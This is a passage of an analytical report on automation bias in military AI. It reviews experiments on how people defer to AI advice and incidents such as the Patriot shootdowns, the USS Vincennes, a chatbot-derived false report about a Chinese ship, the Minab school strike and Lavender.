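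The label "unknown" also doesn't show why a contact is unidentified. *A Transferable Belief Model Approach to Combat Identification* argues that identification systems should convey uncertainty, ambiguity and ignorance to their users. The transferable belief model can assign belief to a group of possibilities without dividing it among them. If a sensor assigns a weight of 0.7 to "hostile or neutral" and leaves 0.3 uncommitted, splitting each weight evenly among the possibilities it covers gives 45% hostile, 45% neutral and 10% friendly. The same percentages could come from good evidence that such contacts are hostile and neutral equally often. An operator who sees only the percentages cannot tell these cases apart, although another sensor reading might settle the question in the first case, while in the second the commander may already have most of what the sensors can provide.

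Developers have to train or configure a language model to abstain, and the usual tests discourage it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, point out that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so a model scores better if it guesses. They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the question and scoring a correct answer as 1, an abstention as 0 and a wrong answer as −*t*/(1 − *t*). With a threshold of 80%, a wrong answer costs 4 points, and a model that is right with probability *p* gains from answering only if

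*p* − 4(1 − *p*) > 0, that is, *p* > 0.8

These are the same four-to-one stakes as in the assembly-line game. A military buyer could base *t* on its own analysts' accuracy, since a model that answers below that level does worse than they would.

### Whether design can replace operator knowledge

The evidence on training gives designers a good argument for having the AI give a score or abstain, because many people wrote poor rules about when to trust an AI or did not follow good ones. A score or an abstention reaches every operator at the moment of decision, including those who have forgotten their training. It can also draw on faint patterns that no instructor could describe, and developers can revise it whenever they revise the network. For conditions that testers have covered thoroughly, it probably conveys a failure mode better than a lesson does.

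The argument weakens when the cases differ from the training data. Developers can adjust confidence scores to match accuracy on test images, but those images represent only the conditions the developers sampled. The Air Force program that General Simpson described was mostly wrong while its confidence stayed at 90%, so with a threshold of 80% it would have abstained on few images, if any. Operators who were used to the program abstaining in difficult cases might even have trusted its labels because it didn't abstain.

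Confidence scores also don't help operators notice missed targets, because an object detector displays scores only for the vehicles it has marked. An operator looking at a hillside with no marks on it can't tell whether no tank is there or the network missed one because it was never trained on tanks under that kind of netting. Developers could add a warning for whole images that look unlike the training data, but an enemy who copied a familiar background would avoid triggering it.

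Operators therefore still need to know which sensors, regions and weather the developers used to check the network's scores, so that they can recognise when a mission falls outside those conditions. The scores cannot provide this knowledge, but it is less than a full list of the network's failures. A unit can help by tracking how often the network abstains, which does not require knowing the correct labels. If the share of abstentions rises from 20% to 60% in a week, conditions have probably changed. A steady share is weaker evidence that conditions have not changed, because a network can be as confident on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones.

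## Automation bias, and the evidence from military samples

Operators who know the conditions in which developers tested a network can still accept a wrong label, either because they did not look at the image or because they looked and believed the network anyway. Both are forms of automation bias. Kahn and colleagues quote a 1996 description by the psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, in which automation becomes a "heuristic replacement of vigilant information seeking and processing", meaning that people use the output as a shortcut instead of looking for evidence.

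### How a wrong output gets through

Operators may check less because they have no time. Suppose 360 images arrive in an hour, and a glance at one takes 5 seconds while a proper check takes 40. An analyst can then check about 51 images and glance at the rest. If 720 images arrive, glances alone fill the hour and the analyst can check none. Knowledge of a failure mode is most useful when there is time to check only some images. Checking 51 images at random would cover only about 14% of the network's errors. In the snow example, 72 of the 360 images show snow and contain 84% of the errors, so an analyst who checked only snow images would cover about 60%.

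People may also check less because they rarely find errors. If a network is right 98% of the time, 49 out of 50 checks find nothing wrong. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with an aid that was constantly highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Kahn and colleagues call it a paradox that better algorithms make the bias more likely, but a better algorithm can still leave fewer errors in the final decisions. If operators catch half the errors of a network that is right 90% of the time, 5% of its outputs are uncaught errors, compared with 2% if they catch none of the errors of a network that is right 98% of the time. The danger is that operators who have stopped checking won't start again when accuracy falls. If they moved north with the network in the snow example, they would let through all of its errors, which make up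 26% of its outputs there.

Other people look at the evidence but give it too little weight, as some students in the Berlin experiments did. Software that makes an analyst open an image before confirming a label would help prevent skipped checks but do little to stop analysts from underweighting what they see.

Operators are sometimes right to leave an automated system alone. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) describes how US Navy pilots keep their hands off the control stick of an F/A-18 during a catapult launch because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can. Kahn also argues that having a person oversee a machine gives a false sense of security unless automation bias is addressed.

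### A prediction that outweighed the patient's data

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes an experiment with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant remotely monitored ten patients and rated their concern about each from 0 to 10. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI's predicted percentage chance that the patient would soon need emergency care, its annotations of the relevant data, both or neither.

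Accurate predictions improved performance by 50% to 60%, while the most inaccurate predictions reduced it by more than 100%. Such a large fall is possible if performance was measured as people's concern for emergencies minus their concern for stable patients, since that difference can be negative. The annotations had very little influence, even when they did not support the prediction. Mike Rayo, one of the researchers, said the prediction, displayed as a solid red bar, "swept everything else away".

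These participants had the evidence against the wrong prediction on the same screen. An analyst who sees a bold "tank" label over an ambiguous vehicle may be in a similar position. Showing the label later or less prominently might help, but the experiment tested neither.

Average results can hide this problem. If the two percentages use the same scale, predictions would have to be badly wrong in about a third of cases before the losses cancelled the gains. A trial on ordinary patients, with only occasional bad predictions, would therefore show a large benefit, so the researchers recommend testing people and AI together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. A military trial could do the same by reporting team accuracy separately for the conditions where the network performs worst.

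### Changing one's mind about a strike

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found that people deferred to a machine even when its advice was random. The researchers told participants they were flying an armed drone, and showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage from a real strike. In each of 12 rounds, eight aerial photographs flashed up for 0.65 seconds each, four with an enemy symbol and four with a civilian symbol. One then reappeared without its symbol. Participants said whether it had shown enemies or civilians, heard a robot's opinion, answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

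The robot disagreed in half the rounds, whether or not the participant was right. It had told participants that it could make mistakes and that the decisions were theirs.

| | 135 undergraduates | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed the answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Final answer correct when the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

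There were only two possible answers, so when the robot disagreed with a participant, it was right only if the participant was wrong. The robot was therefore wrong in about 72% of its disagreements in the first experiment and 65% in the second. Participants could not discover this because nobody told them which answers were correct.

Participants deferred to the robot most when they were unsure. In the first experiment, people who changed their answer had initially rated their confidence at 49 out of 100 on average, compared with 66 for those who kept theirs. After changing, they were no more confident than before. People who thought the robot more intelligent were also more likely to change their answer. The robot's appearance made little difference. In the online experiment, people changed their answers in 67.9% of disagreements with a talking humanoid and 65.1% of disagreements with a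 machine that gave its opinion in a text box.

More reassuringly, people were less willing to change an answer from "civilians" to "enemies" than the other way round. If operators share this reluctance, they may accept a wrong "civilian" label more readily than a wrong "enemy" label. This would protect civilians at the moment of decision, although missing an enemy may also lead to deaths.

Holbrook and colleagues say that their task did not model how militaries identify targets. One important difference is that participants could check the robot's opinion only against their memory once the symbols had disappeared, whereas an analyst can usually look at the image again. But an analyst who reads a machine-written summary without opening the sources has no more to check it against than these participants had.

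### A little knowledge of AI

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested whether people who know more about AI are better at resisting automation bias. They surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own military's aircraft from an enemy's by a few features, practised five times with feedback and then judged ten more aircraft. After most of these judgements, an adviser gave an opinion and participants could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI or a human analyst, whether it had undergone "extensive testing and training" or was still in testing, and whether it was right.

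They scored each person's background in AI from 0 to 1, combining a short quiz with questions about familiarity and experience. They expected people with no background to distrust the AI, people with a little to trust it too much, and people with the most to judge it better. The results of their statistical model are consistent with this pattern. The chance that a person changed their answer after AI advice was 20% at the lowest score, rose to 25%, and then fell to 16% at the highest score.

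The published coefficients show where on the scale this happens. If *B* is the background score, its contribution to the log-odds of switching is

1.289*B* − 1.547*B*²

which is largest at *B* = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Starting from 20% at zero, the formula gives these chances:

| Background score | Chance of changing the answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 20% |
| 0.23 (the average) | 24% |
| 0.42 (the peak) | 25% |
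| 0.86 (close to the highest score anyone had) | 19% |
| 1 | 16% |

The 16% figure therefore seems to describe a person more knowledgeable than anyone in the survey. Three quarters of the respondents scored below about 0.31, so the falling part of the curve is also based on relatively few people. In the raw averages, without the model's adjustments, switching peaked at a lower score, around 0.2, and had begun to fall by 0.31.

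A second problem is that this measure counts every change of answer, including changes from wrong to right. Someone who switches often may be too trusting, or may be making good use of the adviser. A better measure is the share of switches that led to the correct answer. Among people who had done poorly in practice, that share rose with AI background from about 50% to nearly 70%. This supports the idea that knowledge of AI helps people choose which advice to accept, at least when they are weak at the task.

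People were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to follow the AI in the harder rounds, which allowed seven seconds instead of ten and hid one of the features entirely. These rounds always came last, so the increase could be due to time pressure, the missing feature or fatigue. It may also be sensible to rely more on advice when the picture shows less. Of the people who got every practice aircraft right, 18% switched after AI advice, compared with more than 25% of those who got none right. That gap is about as large as the one between people with the least and the most AI background.

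Describing the AI adviser as still in testing acted as a mild warning, but it lowered switching by less than two points on average and made little difference to people who distrusted AI in general. In the Berlin experiments and the drone simulation, general warnings also did little.

### Cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues gave the same aircraft test to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Both groups averaged about 22 years old. The cadets came from a compulsory course in international relations, and 45% of those invited took part in exchange for a few bonus points.

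The main comparison uses the easier rounds because participants in those rounds could check all three features (wing taper, wingtip shape and tail shape) against a guide. Cadets switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 3.9% of the trials counted, compared with 9.0% for the public. When the AI was right, 44.4% of cadets' trials and 45.1% of the public's were classed as algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues conclude that the cadets were less prone to automation bias but equally reluctant to follow correct advice.

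These percentages are easily misread because they are shares of all easy trials with AI advice. Automation bias could occur only when that advice was wrong, which was in about half the trials.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Easy trials with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| AI was right and the person did not switch | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
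| Model's estimate for trials with wrong advice | 8.3% | 18.2% |

Dividing 20 by half of 516 gives 7.8%, and dividing 143 by half of 1,592 gives 18.0%. The researchers' model keeps only the trials with wrong advice and adjusts for differences between the groups, which gives 8.3% and 18.2%. A commander would want to know how often people accept a wrong output when they get one, and these higher figures are closer to measuring that. The cadets' rate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.4% to 12.1%.

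Even these rates include trials in which the person's first answer already matched the AI's wrong one, so they could not switch to it. In practice rounds, cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%. If their first answers in the test were as accurate, cadets gave up a correct answer in about 10% of the trials where they could have, and the public in about 35%. The gap between the groups would then be larger than in the published figures. However, 52% is barely better than guessing between two answers, so many members of the public who switched gave up little more than a guess. Cadets were more accurate, so they had good reason to keep their first answers.

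The result for algorithm aversion has a more serious problem. If the AI was right in about half the trials, the 229 cases would mean that cadets rejected correct advice 89% of the time, and the 718 cases would mean that the public did so 90% of the time. Rates that high are implausible. The counts make sense if they include all the trials in which the person had already answered correctly and the AI agreed. In that case, the similar percentages do not show that cadets and civilians reject good advice equally often, and the counts do not support the paper's finding that aversion was far more common than automation bias in both groups. To measure aversion, the researchers would need to count only trials in which the person was wrong and the AI was right.

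The description of the adviser also affected cadets more than the public. Cadets switched in 8.5% of trials when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, compared with 11.7% and 11.4% for the public. Both kinds of adviser were wrong equally often, so this sensitivity did not improve the cadets' scores. It would help in real use if the description were true, because the description concerned testing "under these conditions", and an operator needs to know that about a network in a new theatre.

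### Whether training explains the gap

Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' military and AI education made them less prone to the bias, but say they cannot prove it. West Point teaches all cadets about working with AI, and made humans and machines its theme for the academic year that ended when the survey took place. The headline of Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) goes further than the study, which compared two existing groups and did not test a course.

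The groups differ in many ways apart from training. West Point selects its students, and cadets who volunteer for a survey from their course director may be more careful than members of an online panel. The public sample answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, when far more people had used AI. The public sample also came from nine countries, and the model does not adjust for country.

The cadets were also much better at the task. A gap remains after the model adjusts for practice scores, but five aircraft are too few to measure skill well. Someone who is right 77% of the time will get all five right 27% of the time, and three or fewer right 33% of the time. Adjusting for such a rough score removes only part of the difference in skill, so some of the remaining gap may be because the cadets were better at recognising aircraft.

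If AI education explained the gap, people with more AI background should have made fewer of these errors. In the model, they did not, and general attitudes to AI did not predict errors either. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the model assumes a linear relationship and could miss one in which errors first rise with AI background and then fall, as Horowitz and Kahn propose.

The cadets' average background score was 0.41, against 0.25 for the comparison group. Kahn and colleagues take this to mean that cadets are further along the curve towards good judgement. The raw averages from the first survey support this reading, because switching had started to fall by a score of 0.31. But that survey's adjusted model peaks at 0.42, which implies that people like the cadets should switch the most. The two studies weight the parts of the score differently, so neither reading is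 secure.

Cadets were also more doubtful than the public that AI is more accurate than humans. Cadets who disagreed outnumbered those who agreed by 6.9 percentage points, while the public agreed by a margin of 26.6 points. An operator with this general doubt would check a network more often in all conditions, in clear weather as well as in snow.

Neither group could have learned where the AI failed, because the researchers made it wrong at random. Cadets who resisted wrong advice did so by trusting their own view of the aircraft. The study therefore does not show whether cadets could learn a failure mode and use it. It also covers only errors of commission. Participants always answered before they saw the AI's answer, whereas an analyst often sees the label and the image together. Holbrook and colleagues suggest that making people think before they receive advice may reduce over-reliance,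 so both groups might have done worse if they had seen the AI's answer with the image.

A better test would randomly assign cadets to take an AI course before or after the survey. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 16% to 8%, each group would need about 255 trials with wrong advice, roughly as many as all 236 cadets supplied in the easier rounds. The researchers could get more of these trials from each cadet by leaving out the human adviser. To separate general caution from knowledge of the system, they could also make the AI fail on a recognisable kind of aircraft, teach this to half of each group, and count how often cadets accept wrong advice and reject correct advice on that kind and on the others.

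Even if training explains the gap, most soldiers do not receive it. Michael Horowitz told Defense One that the study suggests training could reduce automation bias, but that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The cadets will become junior officers, while many of the people who confirm a network's labels are enlisted analysts. Kahn and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with non-commissioned officers, other branches and officers later in their careers.

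### What senior officers say they trust

The evidence on older officers is about trust rather than behaviour. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023, most of them between 36 and 55 years old. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI system used in a war against a major power and rated their trust in it. Lushenko randomly varied nine features across the descriptions, including the system's purpose, precision and autonomy, the casualties that followed and who regulated it. Because the features varied independently, Lushenko could estimate each one's average effect on trust.

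On a scale from 0 to 1, officers' trust averaged 0.70 for systems with maximum precision and 0.59 for those with moderate precision. They trusted AI more for collecting intelligence (0.68) than for strikes, and more when humans kept some control over it and when international rules applied to it. Asked about the same scenario twice, they gave the same answer 87% of the time. These preferences are reasonable and suggest that senior officers do not trust or distrust AI as a whole. In an earlier commentary, *Trust but verify*, Lushenko (2024) also reported that service members doubt the merits of teaming people with machines in a war against a near-equal opponent.

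But the officers could read the system's precision in the description, whereas an operator has to judge it from the conditions at hand. The officers' greater trust in AI for intelligence work could also mislead them. A network that labels a school as a barracks makes the same mistake whether an analyst is updating a map or choosing a target, and a label accepted in the first task may be reused in the second. Officers who trusted the intelligence uses more would then accept errors at the stage where they are easiest to correct.

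What people say about trusting a machine may be poor evidence of how much they rely on it. *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on ethical dilemmas in military settings, found that participants often questioned the robot adviser's moral understanding. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer", and none mentioned following its advice blindly. But people who follow a machine out of habit are unlikely to describe it that way. Holbrook and colleagues recorded decisions as well as opinions, and their participants changed most of the answers that the robot disputed while remaining unsure that it was right.

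## What military incidents show about operators' expectations

Accidents involve the danger and responsibility of real operations, which experiments leave out, but investigators have to infer afterwards what the crew believed. Learning about operators' expectations from an accident requires separating what the system did, what the crew had learned in training, and what they seem to have thought at the time. The oldest cases in this section involve air defence systems that follow hand-written rules. The recent ones involve AI, and most public information about them comes from anonymous officials.

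### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot is a US Army system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and guides interceptors towards them. It can label each object it tracks as friendly, unknown or hostile, based on its position, speed, electronic emissions and reply to an automatic query called identification friend or foe (IFF). In semi-automatic mode, Patriot picks out threats and an operator decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, it fires at anything that meets set criteria unless an operator stops it.

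*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes three friendly-fire incidents involving Patriot during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In one, friendly forces mistook a Patriot battery for an enemy missile site, so the crew's trust in Patriot did not cause it. In the other two, Patriot misclassified a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, and three airmen died. In at least some of the incidents, the system was only in semi-automatic mode, and a person confirmed the attack on a misidentified track.

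The crews' training gave them little reason to question an identification. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. According to the guidance, crews have very little time to decide once the system has classified a target as a ballistic missile. This is true of a real missile, but the classification was the step that failed. An operator who followed this advice when Patriot had labelled an aircraft as a missile would hurry when a second look mattered most. Critics also faulted the training for relying on rote drills instead of practising judgement. Together with Patriot's reported success in the 1991 Gulf War, this training left operators biased towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question", as Kahn and colleagues put it.

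John Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied Patriot crews after the shootdowns, reported that the Army had seen misclassifications in operational tests before the war, but that this information had not reached operator training or standing procedures. If he is right, the crews' misplaced confidence came partly from their training.

A crew also needs to know how many friendly aircraft are in the sky, because that affects how often a "missile" label is wrong. As an invented example, suppose that Patriot labels every enemy missile correctly but also labels one in a thousand friendly aircraft as a missile. If there are 2,000 friendly aircraft for every enemy missile, two out of three "missile" labels will be wrong. During a heavy missile attack with few friendly aircraft, nearly all the labels would be right. A crew that had trained only for the attack would wrongly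 expect the labels to be just as reliable in the first situation.

Better training alone might not have prevented the deaths. A crew that doubted how Patriot had labelled an aircraft would still have needed another way to identify it in time. The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance in 2005 and blamed a series of failures, "some human and some machine". It criticised the displays, software, operating philosophy and protocols. The published conclusions do not establish what each operator was thinking.

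### The USS Vincennes

In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed nearly 300 people. The ship carried Aegis, the Navy's counterpart to Patriot. According to Kahn and colleagues, later analysis found that Aegis had worked correctly and identified the plane as a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, however, reported a descending military aircraft.

The crew of the USS Vincennes had reasons to expect an attack. Their ship was already fighting Iranian vessels, they had received an intelligence warning of an assault that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit another US warship, the USS Stark, a year earlier.

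Kahn and colleagues present the shootdown as harm from a bias against automation, but the facts they give also fit a simpler explanation, that the crew misread the Aegis display under stress. A crew that distrusted Aegis would have seen that it showed a climbing airliner and decided it was wrong, whereas a crew that misread the display may have believed it was following Aegis. Kahn and colleagues write that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. Some students in the Berlin experiments similarly opened the reading that contradicted their aid and then remembered it as normal. More trust in Aegis would have helped a crew that distrusted it, but a crew that misread it needed a clearer display or practice at reading it under pressure.

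It is also unclear what this crew had learned about the system's weaknesses. Kahn and colleagues quote a Navy training manual from 1991, three years after the shootdown, on what to do when a contact does not reply to IFF. Sailors are to consider that the IFF equipment may be malfunctioning, send as many aircraft as possible to the contact, and assume it is an enemy if time is short. This comes closer than anything in the Patriot case to teaching a specific failure and how to respond to it, but it only shows how the Navy taught later crews. The rule for urgent cases is also risky where most aircraft are friendly or civilian.

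### Army and Navy practice

Patriot and Aegis offer nearly the same range of modes, from manual identification to automatic firing, but the two services differ in how they prepare people to use them. The table summarises the contrast that Kahn and colleagues draw.

| | Army, with Patriot | Navy, with Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Official preference | Automatic engagement by default, in guidance from 2002 | Decisions by people |
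| Identifying a track | Operators tended to accept the system's identification | Several qualified sailors take part, and can do it by hand even in an autonomous mode |
| Training | Criticised as rote drills | Warns that parts of the system can fail |
| Fatal error | Operators confirmed wrong identifications | The crew misreported a correct reading |

The contrast shows that an organisation can build trust or doubt into its procedures before an operator sees the system fail. But it is not evidence that the Navy's approach is safer, because the fatal accidents happened 15 years apart in different wars and are too few to compare rates, even if how often each crew used its system were public. The evidence also comes from manuals and staffing, so it cannot establish whether sailors predict Aegis's errors better than soldiers predict Patriot's.

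Both systems follow hand-written rules, so investigators can trace their errors more easily than those of a learned system.

### A chatbot and a Chinese ship

Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that an intelligence report had alarmed the US military in the spring, during the war with Iran. According to the report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* relays CNN's account of how the claim arose and spread:

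1. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest, which had come from the command's Pacific headquarters in Hawaii.
2. The chatbot combined public sources with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo.
3. The analyst used AI again, this time to put the finding into the standard format of an intelligence report, and circulated it.
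4. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft took off.
5. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the report more closely. They discovered that the analyst had used AI and that the chatbot was wrong about the cargo.

The analyst and the readers of the finished report all relied on the chatbot, but only the analyst is known to have realised it. The readers saw a format they were used to trusting. Even an officer who knew every weakness of language models could not have used that knowledge without knowing that a model had identified the cargo. The second use of AI may have added no factual errors, but it made the output of the first look like ordinary intelligence work. Training readers would therefore help only if such reports stated which findings came from a model and pointed to the evidence, in this case the manifest.

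The public does not know what the analyst believed. TechRadar's *It almost started a war* notes that it is unclear what checks anyone made before the report went out, or whether the analyst knew the chatbot had introduced an error. CNN could not establish what the cargo was, or whether the chatbot was a commercial or government product. The analyst may have thought the chatbot was reliable, doubted it but had no time to check, or checked and misread an ambiguous manifest. A lesson on false answers from language models would mainly address the first possibility.

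Keating (2026) nevertheless says in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* that the case looks like a textbook example of automation bias. That diagnosis is plausible but premature, because we don't know what evidence the analyst had. Keating also quotes Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, who says bad intelligence officers failed to question their sources long before AI. In her view, AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment and harder to see where the data came from.

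Știrile ProTV's *Un raport generat cu AI a dus SUA aproape de o operațiune*, a Romanian account of CNN's story, reports that several other sources thought young analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough questioning because they are used to them. Some older officials also said that AI had put analysts under pressure to produce intelligence faster. These are colleagues' impressions, and nobody has reported comparing the error rates of younger and older analysts. Long experience doesn't always prevent people from following a wrong suggestion, as the earlier experiment with radiologists showed.

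Training is also harder to standardise when the tools differ. According to Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*, intelligence experts told CNN that parts of the US government use different tools under different safety standards, with no common standard for verifying their output. An analyst who changes offices may have to learn both a new model's weaknesses and a new set of checks.

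Many outlets carried this story, but they all relied on CNN, so they do not independently confirm it. According to Israel National News' *AI-generated false report nearly triggered US military action against Chinese ship*, four sources said that the military moved to intercept the ship, two that armed personnel were preparing to board, and two that aircraft were in the air. The Pentagon and the Pacific command did not respond to CNN's questions.

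The late check prevented the boarding, but it is unclear what prompted the check. If the military routinely examines the sources behind any report that could lead to a boarding, it would probably catch the next such error too, but it might not if this check happened only because one officer was suspicious.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The most detailed account is the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation based largely on unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's internal inquiry.

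The error began with old intelligence. The school stood on land that had been part of a military compound, and the US military still classified the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility. By 2017, satellite images showed walls separating the school from the base, and a 2018 image showed a football pitch and play markings. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. According to Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike*, staff reviewed the building again in later years and still did not update that database. The site then entered the Maven Smart System with its old classification and was among the targets the system recommended for the first day.

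The officials told Bloomberg that some staff at Central Command, which carried out the strike, expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Maven did not flag the school. Its maker, Palantir, said that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with the contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the data. They added that users often come to understand such tools differently from how the contract describes them.

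If the officials are right, Central Command's staff seem to have mistakenly believed that Maven checked whether intelligence was current, and to have relied on that check. This differs from the mistakes in most of the experiments. The workers who played the assembly-line game, for example, knew what their adviser was for and had to learn when it erred. Telling Central Command's staff that Maven does not check whether intelligence is current might have corrected their belief. A list of failure modes, such as tanks in snow, would not have, because it describes only errors in the things a system does.

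It is not clear why they expected the check, but they may have reasoned about Maven as they would about a person. Maven combines more than 150 kinds of data into one picture, and a staff officer who read that many sources would probably notice when two of them disagreed. Software can put two records on the same map without comparing them. The experiments on mathematics problems found a similar habit of judging an AI by human standards, but nobody has tested whether that habit explains what happened at Central Command.

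A correct belief would have helped only if someone had time to act on it. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials said that Maven had cut much of the work on target lists from hours to minutes. If comparing each site with recent satellite images took 20 minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 333 hours of work, or nearly 17 hours for a team of 20. Central Command had also reduced its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, and no one from such a team reviewed the site. The officials could not say whether a review would have raised doubts about it.

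Checking also requires skill. Retired Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who led Maven in its early years, said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. But he also said that targeting had withered as a career field over two decades, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. The Berlin experiments suggest that staff with little targeting training would be less able to catch a wrong entry, whatever they believed about Maven.

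Palantir has since added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Staff who wrongly expected such a check in February would be partly right today, but only because the software changed. They still need to know how often the check misses a problem, which they can't work out from the number of anomalies it has caught. The check might not have prevented the Minab strike. If it can search only the records that reach Maven, it would not have found the analyst's note from 2019. If it also examines recent images, it might have detected the walls and the football pitch. Staff may also look less carefully for errors because they know the check catches some of them.

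How much AI contributed to the strike is not established. The officials listed over-reliance on it as one of several causes, alongside old intelligence, haste and staff cuts. In March, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and people familiar with the bombing campaign blamed humans. These accounts conflict less than the headline suggests, because relying too much on software is a human error. Summers (2026) writes in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain* that Maven, running Anthropic's Claude, helped generate and prioritise targets in the war, but this describes the campaign as a whole. No public evidence shows whether a learned model ranked the school, or whether anyone would have rejected it as a target if Maven had not recommended it.

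Lawmakers have asked whether a human verified the target, Air Force Times reported, but an official answer may take months. United Nations investigators concluded in September that the United States had failed to do everything feasible to verify that the school was a military target, and that there were reasonable grounds to consider the strike a war crime. They were assessing a legal duty, which does not depend on what the staff expected of their software. The Pentagon's report has been nearly complete for months, officials said. According to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, senior officials intended as of mid-October 2026 to withhold it until at least after the November elections, while the Pentagon said the investigation was continuing. A House defence bill would require the department to give the final report to the Armed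 Services Committee within 30 days of its completion.

### Lavender

The dispute over Lavender, the Israeli system for identifying suspected militants in Gaza, is partly about whether people checked its output at all. Keating cites a report by the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp" for Lavender early in the war, despite evidence that it was wrong as much as 10% of the time. According to +972, when the target was a suspected junior militant, personnel mainly checked whether the person was a man, because the armed groups had no women in their fighting ranks.

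The Israeli military disputes this. It said in 2024 that it did not use AI to identify militants, that the system was a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and that analysts had to examine each target independently. No public record of individual reviews settles which account is right. The error rate is also hard to interpret because it depends on who counts as a militant. Identifying a police officer or a former Hamas member as a militant might be an error under one definition but not another.

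If +972's account is accurate, the check relied on correct but narrow knowledge of the system's errors. Suppose Lavender marks 1,000 people, 100 of them wrongly, and 30 of those 100 are women. Removing the women leaves 970 people, of whom 70, or about 7%, are still wrongly marked. The reviewer would have seen the check work repeatedly and might have felt more confident than the remaining error rate justified.

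If the same account is correct, it also means that some personnel expected about as many errors as the system made and accepted its output anyway. Their understanding of the system would then be fairly accurate, and the harm would come from a decision about how many wrong targets to tolerate. Better training on how the system fails would not change that decision unless commanders also gave reviewers the time and authority to reject targets.

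### What incidents leave out

Accident records cannot show how often operators' expectations are right, because they include only cases where something went wrong. When an operator correctly rejects a wrong image label, nobody opens an investigation. The table compares two invented units whose systems are each wrong 1% of the time.

| | Unit A | Unit B |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs in a year | 100,000 | 1,000 |
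| Wrong outputs | 1,000 | 10 |
| Wrong outputs that operators catch | 995 | 5 |
| Resulting accidents | 5 | 5 |

Unit A's operators catch 99.5% of the errors and Unit B's catch half, but someone who read only the accident reports would see no difference between the two units.

The real numbers are even less complete. TechRadar reports that more than 1.3 million US defence personnel used GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's generative AI platform, within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. The report on the Chinese ship is one known mistake from a military that uses AI on this scale, though it may not have come from that platform. One of CNN's sources said similar false outputs had occurred elsewhere in the intelligence community. We can't tell from the usage figures or the source's remark how well analysts recognise wrong answers without a count of the errors they caught and missed.

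Accidents also misrepresent how common each kind of mistake is. If an operator wrongly accepts a target, people may die and journalists may investigate, but wrongly rejecting one usually has no visible result. Needless overrides, the worse mistake in the snow example, might not lead to an inquiry. A collection of accidents will therefore contain many more cases of excessive trust than of excessive doubt, even if operators make both mistakes equally often.

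A few successes do become famous. Keating recalls Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 correctly judged that a computer's warning of an American missile launch was false. His decision is well known because the stakes were so high. Researchers would learn more about how well such officers understood their equipment from thousands of routine decisions by people in similar posts.

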